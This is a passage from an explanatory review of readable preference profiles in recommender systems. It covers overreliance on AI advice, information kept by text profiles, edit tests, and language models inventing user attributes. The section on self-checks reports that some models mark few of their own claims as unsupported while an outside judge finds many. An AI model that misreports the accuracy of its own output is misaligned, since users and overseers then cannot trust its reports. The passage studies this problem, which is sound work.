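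Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of doing this with 199 participants. Some had to make their own decision first, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

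A film service that made people choose before seeing its recommendations would also take away most of the benefit, because people use recommendations so that they don't have to consider every film. It could reasonably do so occasionally, for instance when it asks someone to confirm a profile.

Systems can also indicate when a prediction is uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings where the wording of an explanation happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people judged more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but mostly didn't know the right one. Bansal and colleagues found something similar when they showed people the case for both answers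 whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less on those items but didn't make better decisions.

This remedy could work better for taste, because someone who doubts a prediction about themselves can rely on their own opinion instead. A preference model also already produces the necessary number. If it gives film A a 55% chance, the page could describe this as a slight leaning and keep "you'll love this" for 90%. But the percentages have to be right, and a model with ten weights and only 20 choices to learn from can easily fit weights that are too large. Its predictions, and the wording based on them, would then be too confident.

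### From questions of fact to questions of taste

People judging predictions about themselves have an advantage over most participants in these experiments. In the multiple-choice tests by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had little information besides the model's answers. They agreed with the model in 82% of their answers, and when they disagreed, they were right only a third of the time. Morris and colleagues found that someone looking at two familiar films knows more about their own preference than an outsider can work out from their past choices. That person can check a prediction in seconds by asking themselves which film they would pick. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, overreliance should be low when checking is this easy.

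The risk of too much trust should be higher for films the person has never heard of, which are also the films for which a recommender is most useful. The viewer knows their own taste but relies on the system to know what the film is like. Predictions about moral dilemmas may also be hard to check, because people without a firm opinion may let a confidently worded sentence settle the matter for them.

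People also get less feedback about their tastes. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every item whether they had been right, which may have taught them to be wary on book reviews. Viewers only find out whether they like the films they watch. If a profile wrongly states that someone isn't into family films, the service will recommend fewer of them, the person will watch fewer, and their viewing record will seem to confirm the profile. They would have to seek out a family film to discover the mistake, and they have little reason to when they have already agreed with a clear, plausible sentence in the profile.

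## Do the words match what the model computes, and what accuracy do they cost?

Profiles written in words usually keep most of the information a model can use to predict someone's choices, and in some tests using them does not reduce accuracy. It is less certain that the predictions depend on what the words mean. Researchers can test both points, but readers can't check either by looking at a profile.

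A profile in words can leave out something that the weights contain, as "likes humor, is not into action" did for the two people in the film example. Researchers measure this loss by giving one predictor only the words and another the weights or the original choices, then comparing their accuracy on held-out data. The words are a bottleneck because the first predictor can't use anything they omit.

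A profile can also describe something that doesn't affect the predictions. Researchers can test for this by editing the words and checking whether the predictions change as they should. If "loves war films" becomes "avoids war films", war films should fall in the ranking, and comedies should keep roughly the same order among themselves.

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. Editing a profile that mentions a single trait may change the predictions exactly as it should, even though the profile omits nearly everything else about the person. A predictor may also get useful information from a text without using its meaning. For instance, if people who rate everything highly tend to get cheerful profiles, a model can learn to predict high ratings from a cheerful tone.

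### How a profile can keep 70% of the information

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, report that written profiles keep more than 70% of the usable information in a person's past ratings. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro some of each person's ratings and had it describe the values behind them. A smaller language model then predicted the person's other ratings, such as whether they would find a comment hateful. The researchers trained one version of the smaller model with the profiles, one with the original ratings, and one with no information about the person. They trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half.

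The score was log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual answer, averaged over all answers. Lower is better. The share of information kept is

(loss with nothing − loss with the profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with the ratings)

Suppose the three losses are 0.60 with no information, 0.53 with the profile and 0.50 with the ratings. The profile then keeps 0.07/0.10, or 70%, of the information in the ratings. The model typically gives the right answer a probability of 55% with no information, 59% with the profile and 61% with the ratings. A profile can therefore keep most of the information in the ratings and still improve predictions only a little, if the ratings themselves don't improve them much.

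The 100% in this calculation is the accuracy a fairly small language model achieved by reading the ratings. A model that fitted weights to the same ratings might have done better or worse, so the calculation doesn't show how written profiles compare with opaque weights.

The result held on all four of the study's large datasets, but the "raters" in one of them aren't people. That dataset contains moral judgements from the standpoint of particular values, rights and duties, and the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a rater. Such a rater should be unusually easy to describe in words. The other three datasets cover opinion polls, hate speech and toxic content.

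The model that writes the profile also matters. Profiles written by two smaller models helped on three of the datasets but not on toxicity. Adding people's demographic details to the profiles usually improved the predictions further, so the profiles had not captured everything relevant about those people.

The researchers took 100 randomly chosen profiles, picked the eight that worked best as a set, and gave each person whichever of the eight best fitted their known ratings. On the opinion poll and toxicity datasets, this worked about as well as giving everyone their own profile, although nearly everyone now had a description written for somebody else. A choice among eight carries at most three bits (2³ = 8), so much of the detail in the individual profiles can't have helped the predictions there. On the other two datasets, individual profiles did clearly better.

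### Labelled features and black boxes

Labelled features can also come close to opaque models in accuracy. *What's In My Human Feedback?* searched pairs of answers, mostly from chatbots, for readable features that predict which answer people prefer. The researchers trained a small network to express the difference between the two answers' embeddings with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then labelled each feature, for instance as "uses emojis".

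The paper scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. The readable features averaged 0.672, and a reward model (a neural network trained directly on people's preferences) averaged 0.766. According to the paper, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. (The two averages give 0.172/0.266, or 65%, so the 67% is probably an average over datasets.)

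These figures imply that the full embeddings scored about 0.705. Only about a third of the 0.094 gap between the features and the reward model therefore came from making the embeddings readable. The rest came from using these embeddings at all, so an unreadable profile based on them would have lost that accuracy too.

However, the 84% figure is for the numerical features, and their labels may fit them loosely. To check a label, the researchers had a language model read it and judge which answer in each of 300 pairs had more of the feature. They kept the label if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. After correcting for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 across 300 pairs is significant, so a label could pass while explaining only 3% of the variation in its feature. Most labels presumably fit much better, and three outside researchers found all 47 features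 they reviewed interpretable. The paper treats the labels as a starting point for looking at examples.

Even an accurate label can suggest the wrong reason for a preference. In one dataset, people were much less likely to choose answers that emphasized environmental sustainability, although three quarters of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability had nothing to do with what these users had asked. A profile that read "dislikes sustainability" would have described the weight correctly but given a wrong impression of the users' views.

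These features also mostly describe what a crowd prefers. Fitting personal weights for the feature on which people differed most, paragraphs versus bulleted lists, raised AUC by at most 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but it came from a single feature and up to 16 conversations per person.

Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, found no loss of accuracy. They had a language model propose concepts that might explain people's preferences, such as clarity or depth of knowledge, and compare pairs of answers on each concept. A regression on these comparisons predicted people's choices about 66% of the time. The best black-box competitor, which combined eight runs of a language model, each given ten examples, also scored 66%.

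But only the last step of this method is transparent. A reader can see how much weight clarity gets, but a language model decides which answer is clearer. Calderon and colleagues had six people check these decisions and found that the model was at least as close to the majority view as an individual person 85% of the time. The task also favored simple models, because it had only 2,800 training examples and most of the preferences came from Reddit upvotes, which are noisy.

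*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026), which comes closer to individual taste, compares records of each user's interactions, free-text profiles, and a table of readable features that a language model derives from those profiles. Text predicted much better than the interaction records when there was little history, and stayed competitive as the history grew. The table kept most of the information in the text. Simple combinations of all three predicted best, so each must have held information that the others lacked.

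### Do predictions follow the meaning?

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether their second model used the meaning of the profiles. For each item, they took the two profiles that led to the most different predictions and had Gemini match each profile to its prediction. One item asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. One profile put the collective good above individual needs, and the other put individual liberty first. One prediction gave a 94% chance of "immoral" and the other a 92% chance of "moral". Gemini matched such pairs correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

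That is good evidence that the words account for the large differences between predictions. But the researchers picked the most divergent predictions, which should be the easiest to match, and the profiles differed in many ways at once. The test doesn't show what happens when a user changes one line, or whether the words also account for the small differences that decide close choices.

Calderon and colleagues tested descriptions of an opaque judge, a language model or reward model that picks the better of two answers without using the descriptions. They fitted their readable model to the judge's decisions, took the four concepts that seemed to influence those decisions most, and had another language model write answers guided by those concepts. If the description is right, the judge should pick these answers.

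With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, answers written to fit the selected concepts beat ordinary ones 86% of the time in one comparison (counting ties as half), while answers written to fit four random concepts won 65%. The advantage over random concepts ranged from about 10 to 21 percentage points across all six comparisons. The random concepts are an important control because telling a model to consider almost any quality might improve its answers. Calderon and colleagues say, however, that their method doesn't identify causes.

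A similar procedure could test a taste profile that a service writes after the fact. Researchers could select some films that match the profile's main traits and others that match random traits, then check whether the recommender ranks the first group higher.

### A recommender that learned generosity instead of taste

Ramos and colleagues claimed that text profiles could replace user embeddings with little loss of accuracy. On Amazon film reviews, the text profiles' typical error was about 0.94 stars, compared with 0.925 for matrix factorization, a standard opaque method that learns a list of numbers for each user and each item. They also took 200 users whose profiles didn't mention a certain feature and had a language model rewrite the profiles to say the users liked it. The share of items with that feature in the top ten rose for every feature they tried.

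Mamie and van den Bergh reproduced the accuracy but found that it depended little on the user's taste. In one variation, they replaced the user's profile with other people's reviews of the film. The system then had no information about the user, yet it achieved the best ranking score of all the variations (0.934, where 1 is a perfect order, compared with at most 0.929 for profiles). The standard test only requires a system to order films that the user had already chosen and rated, and a film's general quality predicts that order well.

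They therefore ran a harder test with 200 users. For each user, every method ranked one film the user had watched and liked among 99 the user had never rated.

| Method | Share of the 99 films ranked below the right one | Right film in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization trained to rank | 81% | 13.0% |
| Most popular films first | 70% | 6.0% |
| Matrix factorization trained to predict ratings | 55% | 2.0% |
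| Text profile with film titles | 54% | 1.5% |
| Text profile with titles and descriptions | 51% | 1.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 1.0% |

The text profiles did hardly better than guessing and much worse than a list of popular films. But matrix factorization trained with the same goal did nearly as badly, so the words don't seem to be the problem. People mostly rate films they have chosen to watch, so the data rarely include a romance fan's rating of a horror film. A model trained on those data can predict ratings quite well by learning which users rate generously and which films most people like.

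The predictions fit this explanation. Across 25 real profiles and 24 items, the profile alone accounted for about 48% of the variation in predicted ratings. The match between a particular profile and item accounted for only 4% when the model's input included titles and 16% when it also included descriptions. The profile therefore mainly affected how high all of a person's predicted ratings were.

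When Mamie and van den Bergh changed a romance lover's profile into a crime lover's, crime films rose only from 28% to 30% of the top 50 recommendations. They also changed the model's internal activity directly, until a simple classifier reading that activity identified the user as a crime fan with near certainty. The average crime film still moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330. So a change can appear in a model's internal activity and barely affect its recommendations.

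The edited profiles were single handwritten sentences, much shorter than the profiles the model was trained on, which may have weakened their effect. The predictor was also GPT-2, a small model from 2019. These limits, and the different films and edits, may help explain why the reproduction's results differ from those of Ramos and colleagues, who found that edits worked. But the ranking test also failed, and it used people's real profiles. The reproduction's conclusion still describes the profiles as a way for users to steer their recommendations, which its own results contradict.

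Highlighting the words that influence a prediction would not have revealed the problem. When Mamie and van den Bergh did this, the most influential words included "widescreen", "however" and "while", and genre words had about half as much influence as the rest. But 11 of the top 20 words also came up in an untrained network with random weights. The highlights partly reflected how rare a word was.

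### Asking for more of one thing and less of another

Other recommenders respond to edits, though usually not by much. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies in the film. For each of these 94 topics, they added a request for more or less of it to ten users' profiles. A language model then scored 100 films for each user, half of which were on the topic. The requests moved films in the right direction for 89 topics when users wanted more and for 76 when they wanted less.

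The paper reports changes in AUC, which the table converts to places in the ranking because these are easier to picture. Each number is how many of the 50 off-topic films the average on-topic film overtook, or fell behind if the number is negative.

| | Request for more | Request for less |
|---|---|---|
| Genres | +5.5 | −3.3 |
| Content warnings | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| All topics | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| All topics, with the topic marked in each film's description | +6.5 | −8.4 |

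When a user asked to avoid films in which the dog dies, those films moved down the ranking by an average of about one twentieth of a place, so an ordinary filter would have served that user better.

The requests worked several times better when the researchers told the system which films were on the topic (last row). The model had therefore mostly interpreted them correctly but lacked the information about the films to carry them out. It was a small model (eight billion parameters), and a larger one would probably have more of that information. But a profile that the system interprets correctly and can't apply looks the same to the user as one that works.

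A second method compared the profile's embedding with each film's. Asking for less of a topic moved films on that topic up the ranking by 2.4 places on average. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, liked or disliked, brings the profile closer to films about it. Someone reading "does not want to see war films" would have no reason to expect war films to move up.

Wording also had some effect. Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence at the end, possibly because it removed earlier statements that contradicted the request.

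### Attributes that nobody mentioned

An edit test can show that a profile drives the predictions, but the profile may still be wrong about the person. If a recommender suggests indie rock because the profile includes "enjoys indie rock", the words match what the recommender computes, even if a language model made up the taste.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often this happens. They gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then judged every claim about the person, and counted those based on a stereotype or on nothing as unsupported. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of claims were unsupported. One human annotator checked 400 of the judgements and agreed with 95% of them on whether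 the claim was supported.

Some of these claims could still be true. The tasks also encouraged guessing. Three facts about someone's job and hobbies aren't enough to describe their apartment, and 58% of the claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27% in the gift task. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Writing a taste profile is closer to this second request, so a careful service should get far fewer invented claims than the headline figure suggests, though a lively "year in review" might get more.

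The models' guesses also make people seem more typical than they are. About a quarter of the unsupported claims were stereotypes. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), language models used 816 people's answers to a short personality test to fill in nine other questionnaires for them. Traits that were correlated in people's real answers were more strongly correlated in the models' versions, about 1.4 times as strongly for Gemini 2.5. Random error in the real answers may explain part of this, but a model that fills gaps in a profile with typical combinations of traits would produce the same pattern. Such a model would be least accurate for people with unusual combinations of tastes.

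Inventions can also build up. Sun and colleagues simulated eight rounds of conversation in which the models kept notes on the user. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each ended with more than 120 inferred attributes per user. GPT-5.5 kept the note "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described a first pleasure trip to a big city. The pilot used only two fictional users, and Sun and colleagues had instructed the models to retain earlier notes, so the totals mean little. The failure to drop a note that no longer fitted is more worrying, because later recommendations may depend on that note.

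Sun and colleagues had models check their own claims as a safeguard and found that the results can't be compared between models. Qwen3-8B marked 13% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, but the judge marked 49% of them, the highest share. Kimi K2.5 marked 58% of its own claims, and the judge marked 43%.

Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer inventions tended to make more of them (rank correlation −0.60). With so few models, the interval runs from −0.90 to slightly above zero, so the negative correlation could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models are lenient and call almost any inference reasonable, in which case the self-reports measure strictness more than accuracy.

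Self-checks are more useful for comparing responses from a single model. For nine of the 12 models, the model's own marks identified its more inventive responses with an AUC above 0.75. A service could therefore use self-checks to decide which statements to confirm with the user, but it would need an outside check to know how many are wrong.

### When readability costs accuracy, and which form misleads most

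Readable profiles lose the least accuracy when the system knows little about each person. With only a few of a person's choices to learn from, an opaque model can't make use of its extra flexibility, while a readable model benefits from starting with plausible dimensions. This is consistent with the advantage of text for users with short histories, and with the film experiment, where named dimensions predicted about as well as principal components after 20 choices.

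Profiles stated in words are likely to lose more accuracy when there is enough data to train a strong opaque model directly on people's choices, as with the reward model that the labelled features couldn't match. They also lose more when a weak language model writes the profile, or when the preference is about something the dimensions don't cover. Combining words with opaque weights can recover the lost accuracy, but the words then explain only part of the prediction.

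A summary written after the fact can mislead readers most, because the model doesn't use it and correcting it doesn't change the recommendations. If the recommendations are good, people may credit them to the summary, including any attributes a language model invented.

A free-text profile is safer in principle when the predictor uses it as input, because the information has to be in the words. This also gives people good reason to believe that their edits will work, but in the system that Mamie and van den Bergh tested, an edit mainly changed the model's estimate of how generously the person rates. A service that lets people edit such a profile should first check that writing "less of this" produces less of it.

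Named dimensions are the least prone to this kind of surprise. If someone lowers their weight on humor, the model must rank funny films lower by a predictable amount, as long as it measures humor roughly as they do. The remaining risk is that a label fits its feature loosely or suggests the wrong reason for a preference. This ranking of the three forms is based mainly on how they work, because the studies tested them on different people and tasks.
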